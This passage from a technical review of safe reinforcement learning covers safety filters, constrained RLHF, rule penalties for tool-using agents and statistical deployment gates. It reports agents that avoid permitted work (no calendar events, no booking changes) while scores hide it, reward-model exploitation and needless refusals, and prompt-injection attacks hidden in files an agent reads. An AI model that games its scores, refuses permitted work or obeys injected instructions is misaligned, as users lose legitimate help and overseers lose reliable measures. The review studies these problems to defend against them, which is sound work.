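- With the old filter, the vehicle collided mainly when its brakes were weak or its mass was high.
- With an updated filter, there were no collisions at any setting. When the brakes were weak, the filter intervened more often and performance suffered. When they were strong, the vehicle reached its goal more often.
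- With an updated filter and 200,000 further training steps for the policy, reward and goal-reaching improved when the accelerating force was high. Elsewhere the effect was mostly small.
- Training a new policy from scratch for 2 million steps had much the same effect as the shorter training.

So safety required updating the filter but mostly not the policy. The researchers expect retraining the policy to matter more for complex machines. They also found that frequent interventions didn't reliably indicate worse performance. The filter intervened more often when the vehicle was lighter or could accelerate harder, but performance stayed similar or improved.

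The updated filter worked this well partly because the simulator supplied the true values. On a real vehicle, brakes wear down without anyone updating the filter's values, and two models can be consistent while both use an outdated value. Stolz and colleagues call consistency a weak form of correctness. The method therefore suits changes that engineers know about, such as a redesign or a measured loss of braking force. For unknown changes, an operator could build the filter for the worst brakes it expects, but a filter built for a force of 0.5 keeps four times the necessary distance from every obstacle while the force is still 2.

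### A safety budget in changing traffic

The surroundings can change as well as the machine. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, describes a filter for driving whose threshold changes at every step. It starts with a ceiling on the total cost of a trip, where cost measures how close the car comes to others, and computes:

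highest cost allowed now = (remaining budget ÷ remaining steps) × traffic factor

The traffic factor is at most 1 and falls when traffic is dense or changing quickly. If the proposed action's predicted risk is too high, the filter replaces it with the action that has the lowest predicted risk.

With a budget of 10 for 100 steps and a traffic factor of 1, the filter first allows a cost of 0.1 per step. If the car has used 8 by the halfway point, the threshold drops to 2 ÷ 50 = 0.04, and if it has used only 2, the threshold rises to 8 ÷ 50 = 0.16. At the last step, the filter would accept an action that used all of the remaining budget. The total stays within the budget, provided the cost estimates are right and some available action always meets the threshold. A cautious start allows more risk later, which an operator who wants the same limit at every step may not expect.

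Tomashevskiy tested one trained policy for each of four simulated driving tasks, with and without the filter, at four levels of change in the traffic. The filter reduced the average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%, but it became less effective as the traffic changed more. Averaged across tasks, the filtered rate rose from 0.15% in unchanged traffic to 1.0% at the highest level of change, while the unfiltered rate rose from 7.5% to 8.2%.

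These results are weak evidence for the adaptive threshold. The only comparison is with an unfiltered policy, so a filter with a fixed threshold might have done as well. The detailed results also seem to contain copying errors. In the merging task, the unfiltered policy has the same standard deviation for collision rate, proximity risk and minimum distance, even though these have different units, and its collision rate is listed as 0.1992 and its minimum distance as 19.92.

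### Writing down the limits of a cooling plant

A real plant changes in more ways than a simulated one, and nobody has a complete list of its limits. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes trials by Google, DeepMind and the equipment company Trane at a university and at a commercial building with shops, flats and a clinic. The agent controlled the chiller plant, which makes the cold water that cools the air. Every five minutes it chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps. Its reward was just the negative of the energy used.

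A configuration file listed the limits as inequalities, 59 on actions and 24 on sensor readings. An action limit might be "chiller 1 setpoint ≤ 42 °F", which the software can guarantee by never sending a higher value. A reading limit might be "highest water temperature over the coming period ≤ 45 °F", which also depends on the weather and earlier actions. The engineers could tolerate small violations of the reading limits, but found it very hard to get people to name penalty weights for them. So they used a filter that would keep the readings within these limits if its predictions were correct.

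At each decision, the software generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that met the action limits. Ten neural networks then predicted the energy use and each limited reading for every combination. A combination stayed in the running only if:

average prediction + standard deviation of the ten predictions ≤ limit

With a limit of 45 °F, a predicted average of 44.6 °F passes if the standard deviation is 0.3 °F but fails if it is 0.6 °F. This leaves more margin for error when predictions are less certain. The agent usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for uncertainty. In 5% of decisions, it tried a promising but less certain combination to learn more. The building's own control system then checked the action again and could change it before it reached the equipment.

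The fallback controller was Trane's ordinary rule-based program, which ran the plant by default until an operator switched to the agent. The program took over again automatically if the agent exceeded a limit by more than a tolerated amount or found no permitted action. Either company could also switch the agent off by hand, and Trane then had to switch it back on.

To measure savings, Luo and colleagues ran the agent and the ordinary program on alternate days for three months at each site and compared hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. The agent used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, even though engineers had tuned the ordinary program beforehand. The agent kept readings within their limits most of the time, about as often as the ordinary program did, which is a good result for a cooling plant but falls short of zero violations.

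The limits themselves caused some violations. A few limits were so tight that the ordinary program broke them too, and some combinations left no permitted action. The staff found that the ordinary program sometimes took useful actions that the agent's limits forbade, so they relaxed those limits. Facility managers could easily say whether a given situation was acceptable, but they had never needed to list every unacceptable one.

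Early versions of the filter's model predicted almost entirely from the plant's current state and gave little weight to the proposed action, because the ordinary program had rarely varied its settings. Their predictions were accurate on average but useless for choosing between actions. The engineers wrote tests of known relationships, such as how energy use changes with the number of chillers, and relied mainly on the combined score to decide whether to deploy a new model. Dalal and colleagues similarly found that training data that produced a more accurate model could produce a worse safety layer.

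Retraining the model every day helped it follow gradual changes, such as dirt building up in the chillers, but cleaning a chiller or recalibrating a sensor changed the data suddenly. The model for most settings looked only 15 minutes ahead, while a chiller could not switch on and off more than once in two hours. The engineers therefore left the number of running chillers to fixed rules.

### Before and after the trials

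The trials built on a system for Google's own data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes that system, which also checked each action twice, once in the cloud and once on site, and let operators take back control at any time. It was deliberately restricted to a narrow operating range, which reduced its savings somewhat. Over nine months, its improvement on past efficiency rose from 12% to about 30%.

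A more recent deployment puts the temperature limits in the reward. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a data centre's past records and tested it there for 2,000 hours. It saved 14 to 21% of cooling energy without violating any safety or operational limit. For each cold-aisle sensor, the reward subtracts a weight times:

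ln(1 + exp(temperature − threshold))

This penalty is 0.13 at two degrees below the threshold, 0.69 at the threshold and 2.13 at two degrees above it. Because it starts below the threshold, it gives the agent an incentive to keep some distance from it. The result shows that a penalty can work in a production plant, at least under the test conditions. It doesn't show how the same weights would perform in another server room, and the savings aren't directly comparable with those of Luo and colleagues because the baselines differ.

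The review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) cites work in which training an agent to imitate an existing controller and then correcting the agent's actions led to far fewer temperature violations than shaping the reward. It also reports that learned controllers have performed worse in the field when conditions changed. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) still lists safe exploration and the difficulty of interpreting policies among the obstacles to learned cooling control.

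### What an auditor can check

An auditor can check a filter without understanding the policy, by reading the list of rules and using a log of proposed and executed actions to see whether the filter applied them. Limits on actions are the easiest to audit, since a setpoint of 43 °F plainly breaks a limit of 42 °F. For limits on outcomes, the auditor also has to test the model. In the vehicle experiment, that means measuring the mass and the braking force. In the cooling plant, it means testing ten neural networks that change every day, so approving Monday's model gives little assurance about Friday's. There the auditor would do better to examine the retraining procedure and the tests each new model must pass.

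The tests should concentrate on actions near the limits, because the agent's search tends to find the model's mistakes. If the cooling model wrongly approves 1 in 1,000 combinations, then 100 of 100,000 candidates will pass even though they break a limit. If breaking the limit saves energy, those 100 will tend to rank near the top, so the chance that the agent picks one is much higher than 1 in 1,000. The margin for uncertainty helps only if the ten networks' predictions differ where they are wrong. Daily retraining can correct such an error, but only after the plant has broken the limit and recorded the result.

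A faulty sensor can also make an agent appear to meet a limit. At one point in the cooling trials, the chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, where the 45 °F limit applied. The agent learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which produced a reading of 45 °F at the supply pipe. Luo and colleagues present this as a sensible correction for a miscalibrated sensor, which it was if the supply sensor was accurate. An auditor would need a third thermometer to check that. If the supply sensor was the faulty one, the water was 2 °F too warm even though the reading met the limit.

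Action filters, like the rule engines that check a language model's tool calls, can enforce only the limits that someone has written down. If the operators had forgotten the two-hour rule for chillers, an agent rewarded only for saving energy could have switched them on and off as often as that saved power, wearing out the equipment without a recorded violation. Comparing the agent's behaviour with the ordinary program's is one way to find such gaps. In the cooling trials, this comparison revealed limits that were too strict. It could also reveal an action that the ordinary program never took and that nobody had thought to forbid.

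## Language models: harmlessness ceilings and rule penalties

No instrument measures how harmful a text is, so developers who want to limit harmful answers train a second model to score them. A ceiling on that score is therefore subject to the second model's errors. Limits are easier to check when a language model acts through tools, for example by sending a payment or deleting a file, because a short program can determine whether a call breaks a written rule. In a 2026 experiment, training an agent on such a program's decisions cut the share of runs with a violation from 37% to 10%. Stopping the remaining violations still required running the program while the agent operated.

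### Safe RLHF: a ceiling on a learned harm score

Developers commonly tune chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model is trained to produce answers that the reward model scores higher. Each preference combines helpfulness and harmlessness in one judgment, though the two can conflict. Clear instructions for a crime help the person who asked but harm others, and refusing avoids that harm without giving the person any help.

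Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated the two. Their crowdworkers ranked answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They also labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, fraud and privacy violations. A reward model R learned from the helpfulness rankings. A cost model C learned from the harm rankings and the labels, so that a score above zero means harmful and a score below zero means harmless. The original aim was:

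maximise the average of R, subject to: C ≤ 0 for every answer

Guaranteeing this for every possible answer is hard with reinforcement learning, so Dai and colleagues relaxed the limit to an average:

maximise the average of R, subject to: average of C ≤ ceiling

The ceiling was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. It was meant to control the probability of harmful answers, but it limits only the average score, which doesn't determine that probability. An average of −3 could mean that every answer scores −3 and none is harmful, or that three answers in four score −6 and the fourth scores +6, in which case a quarter are harmful.

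Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small open model, with the Lagrangian method. For comparison, they trained models to maximise R − w × C with seven fixed weights. Weights of 0.01 and 0.5 were too low and weights of 5, 10 and 100 too high, so one objective improved at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 worked better, but GPT-4 judged that they improved the model less than the Lagrangian method's adaptive weight did. One likely reason is that the fixed penalty applies to the whole harm score, so it keeps rewarding the model for making harmless answers more harmless, whereas the adaptive weight falls once the average harm score is below the ceiling.

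After three rounds, crowdworkers judged 2.45% of the model's answers harmful, down from 53.08%, and human raters also found the answers more helpful. The ceiling can't account for all of the improvement, because each round added newly labelled answers and the later rounds added prompts from researchers who had attacked the previous version. Dai and colleagues write that checks before and after the model's answer are still warranted.

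### Later versions

Most work since then has tried to strengthen the guarantee. Safe RLHF gives no formal assurance that the trained model meets its ceiling, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds one that holds with high probability. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) introduces two algorithms that don't fit a reward model first, and proves that they converge. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (November 2026) requires every version of the model that runs during training to meet the harmlessness limits, including versions perturbed to collect feedback.

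*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates an answer.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, went back to a fixed weight, but applied it only to the violation, like the exact penalty in the building case:

score = average of R − w × (amount by which the average of C exceeds the ceiling)

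If rewards range from 0 to 10, a model can gain at most 10 by exceeding the ceiling, so a weight of 100 keeps the violation of the best-scoring model at or below 0.1. The paper's theorem sets the weight to the largest absolute reward divided by the allowed violation. That is enough if rewards are never negative, but otherwise the weight may have to be twice as large. Pandit and colleagues use a moderate weight without calculating this bound. Human evaluators preferred their model in about 60% of comparisons. Like Safe RLHF's ceiling, the limit applies only to an average.

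### Errors in the score

The ceiling of 25 in the robot benchmarks limits the number of steps with unsafe contact, which anyone can count. A ceiling of −3 is meaningful only for the cost model that produces the scores, and that model makes mistakes. In Safe RLHF, the cost model correctly classified 96% of test answers as safe or unsafe in the first round, but only 86% in the third.

In one example from Pandit and colleagues, a user asks how a character in a novel could realistically pick a lock, and the response says that the character would need a lockpick and so should call a locksmith or wait. Safe RLHF's cost model scores this response as unsafe, at 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1. It even gives 0.70 to a refusal to help someone obtain government data, apparently because the refusal contains the words "dangerous" and "unethical".

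Pandit and colleagues blame the training method as well as the keywords. When the cost model learns from a comparison of two harmless answers, it has to give one of them a higher cost. Five answers to the same prompt produce ten such comparisons but only five labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels and push a harmless answer's cost above zero. Training under a ceiling on this score encourages a language model to avoid harmless words and topics, and the model may never learn that some answers without the keywords are harmful. Pandit and colleagues trained their own cost model on labels alone. It agreed with human judgements about 92% of the time, which is better but still leaves errors that a language model can learn to exploit.

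Training tends to exploit flaws in the reward model. In over-optimisation, the learned score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure first improves and then declines. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes models that repeat rare words because a quirk of the reward model scores them highly. It also lists needless refusals among the common signs of over-optimisation in early chat models.

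A filter based on a learned score has a similar weakness, even if it is right almost all the time. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, analyse a system that generates N answers, discards those that a safety model rejects, and returns the remaining answer with the highest learned reward. Suppose that 1 answer in 100 is unsafe, passes the filter anyway, and has a higher reward than any safe answer. The system then returns an unsafe answer whenever at least one of the N is of this kind, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^N:

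| Answers generated | Chance of returning an unsafe answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

This is the same problem as in the cooling plant, where a search through 100,000 combinations tended to find the prediction model's mistakes. Generating more answers does little harm if the unsafe ones that pass the filter score no higher on average than the safe ones and their scores vary no more. But a harmful answer is often more complete than a cautious one, so a reward model for helpfulness may well score it higher. In experiments with language models, Wachi and colleagues found that an unsafe answer became more likely to outrank every safe one as the number of answers grew.

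Choosing less aggressively limits the damage. The analysis uses a coefficient that equals 1 when the system picks at random among the answers that pass, and grows as the system concentrates on a few of them. If 1% of the passing answers are unsafe and the coefficient is 2, the chance of returning an unsafe answer is at most:

0.01 + √((2 − 1) × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 11%

This holds no matter how many answers the system generates. But no selection rule of this kind can detect which answers the filter wrongly let through, so only a better filter can remove them.

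An operator who trains a language model with a learned harm score therefore still needs a check at run time, preferably one that doesn't rely on the same score. If the same cost model is used to train the language model and then to filter its answers, a harmful answer that it scores as safe is neither penalized in training nor blocked at run time.

### RLVP: penalties for single actions

A program can check some rules without a learned score. For example, it can tell whether an agent phoned a customer outside business hours by comparing the time of the call with those hours. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) train agents with penalties for breaking such rules. Their motivating example is an agent that phones a bank to settle a billing dispute. The agent might succeed sooner by skipping the authentication steps or calling repeatedly, and a reward for settled disputes would encourage both.

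Li and Shi tested the method on substitutes for phone calls, including simulated customer service, system administration and theorem proving, because a live call can't be repeated under controlled conditions.

In their method, a rule engine checks each action together with the situation just before it. The engine attaches a penalty to each action that breaks a rule and a credit to each action that fulfils an obligation, such as completing authentication. The reward for finishing the task remains separate.

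This changes what the agent can learn, because the training algorithm compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose all four attempts in a group solve the task, but one deletes a file without permission. With a reward of 1 for success and nothing else, every attempt scores exactly the average, and the agent learns nothing from the group. With a penalty of 1 for the deletion, the scores are 0, 1, 1 and 1. The average is 0.75, and the attempt with the deletion is well below it. The penalty also helps if all four attempts fail, since some will have broken fewer rules than others. (The actual method normalises penalties and task rewards separately, which this example leaves out.)

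In the simulated tasks, agents trained only on success solved the tasks but broke rules in nearly every run. With the penalties and credits, almost all runs broke no rules, and success stayed high. Li and Shi then tried TerminalBench, a set of tasks where the agent runs real commands on a computer and can do real damage, such as deleting a database. The table gives averages over five training runs of a small model.

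| | Reward for success only | With rule penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| Violations per run | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Productive actions per run | about 4 | about 13 |

The difference in tasks solved is within the variation between training runs. Violations fell by more than 80%, and not because the agent had become passive. But the model was too weak for most of the tasks, so the result doesn't show how much the penalties would reduce the number of tasks a capable agent solves.

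An average of 0.66 violations per run is also too many if the limit is zero. The rule engine already recognises these commands, so an operator could use it as an action filter to block them. Training would still be worthwhile, since the filter would interrupt the agent less often.

### Four rules against learning to do nothing

A penalty for bad actions can teach an agent to stop acting, like the car that stays parked. The TerminalBench figures show how easily this could happen if the rewards and penalties were simply added up. With 1 point per solved task and a penalty of w per violation, the agent trained only on success would average 0.122 − 3.71w. This is negative for any w above about 0.033, while an agent that does nothing scores zero. Solving tasks without violations would score higher still, but the agent first has to discover how. Li and Shi propose four design rules:

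1. Penalise specific actions that a program can recognise, and never a lack of progress. An agent can avoid every "unproductive step" by taking no steps.
2. Keep the reward for finishing the task. In a theorem-proving test with only a penalty for errors, success fell to zero in all three training runs.
3. Give credit for the compliant action as well as penalising the violation. Without the credit, agents learned to comply more slowly and less reliably. It is no guarantee, since adding a credit to the penalty in the theorem-proving test rescued only one run of three.
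4. Make sure that the agent can discover the compliant action and can't fake it. In one task, writing to a protected file silently failed unless the agent had first read another file and requested access. The agent never tried this, so no reward could reinforce it. One demonstration was enough for perfect success on new versions of the task.

The fourth rule also excludes learned judges. Li and Shi replaced the rule engine with the model's own judgement of its actions, which caught every violation and was right in 94% of the cases it flagged. Agents trained on these judgements solved no tasks and averaged 0.94 violations per run, compared with 0.38 for agents trained on the exact rules. Li and Shi call the exact rules decisive in every run, but they report a success rate of 33% with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points, which three runs would produce if one succeeded completely and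 the other two failed.

Exact rules also have limits. In an airline customer-service test, general rules such as "confirm before calling" led the agent to stop making risky calls altogether. Rules based on the airline's policy avoided this, but agents trained with them did no better on average than agents trained only on success. Such rules can determine whether a booking change is allowed, but not whether it is the one the customer wants.

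### Training on a filter's refusals

Yu (2026), in *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, starts with a rule engine that already works as an action filter. It checks each tool call against rules derived from a one-page written policy. For example, the agent may not send money to someone whom the user hasn't named and who doesn't appear in the account history. Normally the engine refuses such a call and the model stays the same, so the agent keeps attempting forbidden calls. Yu uses the refusals to train the agent:

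1. The agent attempts each training task several times without the filter.
2. The engine replays the recorded runs and marks every call it would have refused.
3. The agent learns to imitate its own successful runs that contain no marked calls.
4. In a further stage, the agent learns to prefer one of these runs to a run on the same task that broke a rule. The second run ends right after the forbidden call, so that the training focuses on that call.

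The tasks come from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles banking, travel and office work while attackers hide instructions in the messages and files it reads. The table gives results for a small open model on tasks not used in training, with the filter switched off.

| Training | Runs with a violation | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
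| Imitating successful runs | 30.8% | 5.4% | 35.4% |
| Imitating successful runs without violations | 28.8% | 5.5% | 40.2% |
| Then preferring them to runs with violations | 10.3% | 0.5% | 39.9% |
| Then preferring them to failed runs without violations | 31.9% | 6.5% | 41.0% |
| Then preferring them to runs with successful attacks | 22.0% | 0.4% | 40.2% |

Using the engine to filter the examples lowered the violation rate by only two percentage points, about as much as the rate varied between training runs. Only 71 of the agent's 570 successful runs contained a violation, so there was little to filter out. The large improvement came from showing the agent its violations as examples of what not to do. Using successful attacks as those examples instead stopped the attacks just as well but left twice as many runs with violations, because an agent can make a forbidden call even when the attack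 fails.

Some of this carried over to unfamiliar tasks. Yu trained one agent only on banking and travel tasks, and its violation rate on office tasks fell from 34.8% to 16.7%. The rate was 14.1% for an agent that had also trained on office tasks. The office tasks had their own rules but shared two tools with the travel tasks, and most of the improvement was on those tools. The share of runs with a forbidden email fell from 16.1% to zero, while the share with a forbidden file deletion rose from 3.9% to 8.3%. Against a differently worded attack, the agent trained on all three areas had a violation rate of 11.0%, compared with 37.7% for the untrained agent. These transfer results come from single training runs.

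Part of the improvement came from the agent avoiding actions. Its completion rate on travel tasks fell from 33.3% to 16.7%. The test tasks that required a change all involved creating a calendar event, which the trained agent stopped doing, so its completion rate on these tasks fell from 64.3% to zero. Yu suggests that an agent must see a tool used in both permitted and forbidden ways to learn the difference, but finds that even this isn't always enough, since the training data contained 25 legitimate calendar events.

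An overall success rate can hide such avoidance. In a separate airline test, the preference stage led the agent to change no bookings in 60 simulated conversations. It still passed 31.7% of them, compared with 21.7% for the untrained model.

### Keeping the filter after training

Yu recommends leaving the filter on. With it on, the trained agent still attempted a forbidden call in 8.8% of runs, compared with 39.2% for the untrained agent, but no attack succeeded against either agent. The filter lowered the trained agent's completion rate from 40.0% to 36.0%, so the operator has to weigh this loss against the remaining violations.

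An auditor can replay a recorded run through the engine and see which rule each refusal relied on, which also makes errors in the rules easier to find. One user asked the agent to "add an event" to a calendar, and the engine refused because "add" wasn't among the twelve request words in its rule. The same rule was also too loose, because once the user had requested any change, it allowed any calendar event. In a run with one of the comparison agents, an attacker's event got past the filter this way. The reported violation rates don't include such misses, because the same engine counts the violations. The benchmark records successful attacks separately, so their rate is a useful second measure.

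Yu advises replaying the untrained model's runs before training to check that the engine doesn't refuse legitimate requests. Without this check, the agent could learn to avoid permitted actions.

### Anchor: full credit only when every constraint passes

Scores for business tasks can also reward inaction. *Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026) cites a finding that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks in a well-known benchmark. The paper's own benchmark has 300 tasks in Odoo, a program companies use to manage orders, stock and production. A typical task is to fulfil customer orders on time at the lowest cost, subject to rules such as suppliers' minimum quantities.

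The reward combines three scores from 0 to 100. The first, c, is the percentage of constraints that the final plan meets. The second, o, measures how close the plan comes to the best possible one, and the third, h, measures record-keeping:

reward = 0.25 × c, if any constraint fails

reward = 0.25 × c + 0.60 × o + 0.15 × h, if every constraint passes

A plan that meets 90% of its constraints therefore earns 0.25 × 90 = 22.5 points, however cheap it is. A plan that meets them all earns 25 points plus up to 75 for cost and record-keeping. On tasks that minimise spending, o is 100 × exp(−5 × overspending), where overspending is the fraction by which the plan's cost exceeds the lowest possible cost. The scores in the table are calculated for plans with perfect records.

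| Plan | Reward |
|---|---|
| Meets 90% of constraints, any cost | 22.5 |
| Meets 99% of constraints, any cost | 24.75 |
| Meets all constraints, costs twice the minimum | 40.4 |
| Meets all constraints, costs 10% over the minimum | 76.4 |
| Meets all constraints at the minimum cost | 100 |

The constraint part gives an agent some credit for getting closer to a valid plan, but no saving can make up for a broken constraint. In some tasks, an untouched database already satisfies some of the constraints, so Rana and Ivanov add checks that set the reward to zero if the agent leaves the relevant records unchanged.

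The formula ranks finished plans correctly, but an agent trained on it could still choose a risky one. Suppose it can choose between a safe plan that costs 10% over the minimum and a minimum-cost plan that misses one constraint in 100 if a delivery is late. The safe plan scores 76.4. The risky plan scores 100 if the delivery arrives on time and 24.75 if it doesn't, so its average score is higher when the chance of a late delivery is below about 31%. Like the crash penalty for cars, the reward implies a tolerated failure rate, which here depends on how much the agent can save.

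Rana and Ivanov use the reward only to test agents, not to train them. In 15,000 trials with models from the first half of 2026, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, agents met every constraint in 25.9% of trials and found the best plan in 17.4%. When they met every constraint, their average score for o was 93.4, so breaking rules was a much bigger problem than spending too much.

If a company trained an agent on this reward, it would still have to enforce the constraints when the agent was in use, but an action filter could cover only some of them. A filter can refuse an order below a supplier's minimum quantity, but it can't check whether the deliveries cover every customer's order, because that depends on the whole plan. The company could instead let the agent draft a plan, check the draft against all the constraints, and place the orders only if it meets every one. Those checks should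 not rely on figures that the agent can change. In the benchmark, agents can edit the price on a purchase order, so the scoring program takes prices from the supplier's list and fails any order whose price doesn't match.

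## Landing controllers and a paper mill: the gate as a statistical test

A deployment gate relies on a limited number of test runs, so an agent can pass by luck. Suppose a landing controller must land safely at least 95% of the time, and it does so in 96 of 100 tests. The chance that its true success rate meets the requirement is only slightly above 50%. Two studies from 2026 propose gates that account for this uncertainty, one for simulated landings and one for a simulated paper mill and chemical plant. Both gates can withhold a decision when the evidence is unclear. The second gate's error rate rose more than fourfold when conditions moved away from those it was built for.

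### How many safe landings are enough

Jiang and Yang trained controllers to land a simplified aircraft in two dimensions, with random disturbances and starting conditions. A landing counts as safe only if, at touchdown, the position, vertical speed, horizontal speed and pitch angle are each within a tolerance and both landing legs touch the ground. The gate tests these six conditions together, because a controller can do well on each and still fall short overall. If it met each condition in 99% of landings and the failures never coincided, only 94% of its landings would be safe.

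Let p be the controller's true probability of landing safely. Before any test, Jiang and Yang treat every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. The gate therefore starts out sceptical, with only a 5% chance that p is 0.95 or more. After S safe and F unsafe landings, the weight of each value of p is proportional to:

p^S × (1 − p)^F

The posterior probability of meeting the requirement is the share of the total weight at 0.95 and above. With a uniform prior, it has a simple equivalent, where n is the number of landings so far:

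posterior probability = chance that a controller failing exactly 5% of the time has more than F failures in n + 1 landings

If a borderline controller would almost always fail more often than the tested controller did, the tested controller is probably better than borderline. The table shows the result after 100 landings.

| Safe landings out of 100 | Probability that the controller meets the 95% requirement |
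|---|---|
| 90 | 0.01 |
| 94 | 0.24 |
| 95 | 0.39 |
| 96 | 0.57 |
| 97 | 0.75 |
| 98 | 0.89 |
| 99 | 0.96 |

The gate approves a controller when this probability reaches 0.95. In a test of 100 landings, that requires at least 99 safe ones. If there are no failures, the probability after n landings is 1 − 0.95^(n + 1), which passes 0.95 at 58 landings. With one failure, the controller needs 92 landings to pass, and with two it needs 123.

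Stricter requirements need much longer tests. It takes 298 landings without a failure to show with the same confidence that a controller lands safely 99% of the time, and 2,994 to show that it does so 99.9% of the time. The warehouse robot's limit of 1 fast encounter in 1,000 matches the 99.9% requirement, so its operator would need almost 3,000 test encounters without a fast one.

A gate this strict also rejects good controllers. A controller whose true safe-landing rate is 98% has only a 40% chance of landing safely at least 99 times in 100. Jiang and Yang focus on false approvals, which they consider more dangerous, and leave false rejections to later work.

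The number of landings required also depends on the prior. An operator could count earlier experience with similar controllers as 19 safe landings in the prior, and the controller would then need 39 perfect landings instead of 58. That may be reasonable, but someone who sees only the final probability can't tell how much of it came from the test.

### Twelve checkpoints and one approval

In the experiments, the gate recalculated the probability after every landing. It approved a controller at 0.95 or above, rejected it at 0.05 or below, and otherwise continued testing. Each test ran for at least 30 landings and at most 100. At 30 landings, the gate rejected a controller that had failed four or more times, but three failures gave a probability of 0.07, so testing continued.

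Jiang and Yang tested 12 checkpoints, which are copies of a policy saved during training. Ten came from PPO, the standard algorithm in the robot benchmarks, after 1 to 10 million training steps. The other two came from SAC, another common algorithm. The table shows eight of the 12 checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Safe landings | Posterior probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 1 million steps | 41.3% | 0.00 | Reject |
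| PPO, 2 million | 89.8% | 0.01 | Reject |
| PPO, 4 million | 78.9% | 0.00 | Reject |
| PPO, 7 million | 94.1% | 0.24 | Undecided |
| PPO, 8 million | 87.2% | 0.00 | Reject |
| PPO, 10 million | 95.7% | 0.57 | Undecided |
| SAC, 1 million | 88.0% | 0.00 | Reject |
| SAC, 2 million | 99.0% | 0.96 | Approve |

The gate rejected nine of the 12 controllers within 32 landings, left two undecided after 100 and approved one. A simpler gate that approves any controller with at least 95% safe landings would also have approved the PPO checkpoint at 10 million steps. That checkpoint landed safely 95.7% of the time, but under the posterior there is a 43% chance that its true rate is below 95%.

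Reward was a poor predictor of approval. It generally rose during PPO training, while the share of safe landings fluctuated, falling from 94.1% at 7 million steps to 87.2% at 8 million. The reward accumulates over the whole flight and partly reflects how steadily the aircraft approaches, whereas safety depends on the touchdown. An operator who always deployed the latest checkpoint could easily replace a borderline controller with a clearly worse one.

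A posterior of 0.95 does not mean that only 5% of inadequate controllers pass. The gate can stop as soon as the results are favourable, which gives a controller several chances to pass. One with a true success rate just under 95% would pass about 8% of the time, compared with 4% if the gate waited for all 100 landings. Testing many checkpoints adds further chances. Jiang and Yang have not yet measured how often their gate gives the wrong result over many repeated tests.

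### A contract for a paper mill

Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, start from a written specification of what the gate has to establish, which they call a deployment contract. They apply it to policies for two simulated plants. One is a paper mill, where the policy must keep the paper's weight per area within 2% of its target and its moisture within 1.5%. The other is the Tennessee Eastman process, a public simulation of a chemical plant with 21 kinds of disturbance. The contract has four parts:

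- The operating conditions, of which 70% are normal and 30% are stressful, for example with noisy sensors or delayed controls.
- The highest acceptable probability of failure under those conditions, 5%.
- The permitted risk of a false approval, 10%.
- The fallback controller that runs the plant when the gate doesn't approve the policy.

The contract also needs a definition of failure. Jang and colleagues give each run a score:

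score = 1 − (0.5 × violation rate + 0.3 × tail risk + 0.2 × recovery time)

Tail risk measures how bad the worst 5% of outcomes are, and recovery time is a fraction of the run's length. A run fails if its score is below 0.8.

This brings a weighted sum back into the gate. A run with a violation rate of 30% loses 0.15 points and still passes if the other two terms add up to less than 0.05. A customer buying the mill's paper might have thought the 2% limit on the paper's weight was the requirement. Jang and colleagues chose the weights in the sum from knowledge of the process, and found that changing them by 20% moved the rate of false approvals by 1.2 percentage points.

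The choice of operating conditions can matter more. Suppose a policy fails in 1% of normal runs and 14% of stressful ones. If 30% of runs are stressful, it fails in 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 14% = 4.9% of them overall, which is within the contract's 5% limit. If half are stressful, it fails in 7.5% and misses the limit. An operator who wanted this policy approved could keep the 5% limit and write the contract to assume a smaller share of stressful runs.

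### Deploy, refuse or abstain

The landing gate tests each controller directly and counts failures. The gate of Jang and colleagues predicts whether a policy is safe, using what it has learned from other policies:

1. It simulates the policy mainly in conditions close to the border between passing and failing, with a preference for conditions that the contract makes common. This takes about 152 runs.
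2. A small neural network, trained on 200 other policies, turns the results into a predicted risk between 0 and 1.
3. To find out how wrong such predictions can be, the researchers take another 500 policies and test each one in fresh conditions drawn from the contract. A policy that fails in more than 5% of them is unsafe. The prediction errors for these policies determine a safety margin, m.
4. The gate deploys the new policy if its predicted risk plus m is at most 0.05. It refuses if the predicted risk alone is above 0.05, and otherwise abstains.

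With a margin of 0.02, for example, the gate would deploy a policy with a predicted risk of 0.01, abstain at 0.04 and refuse at 0.08.

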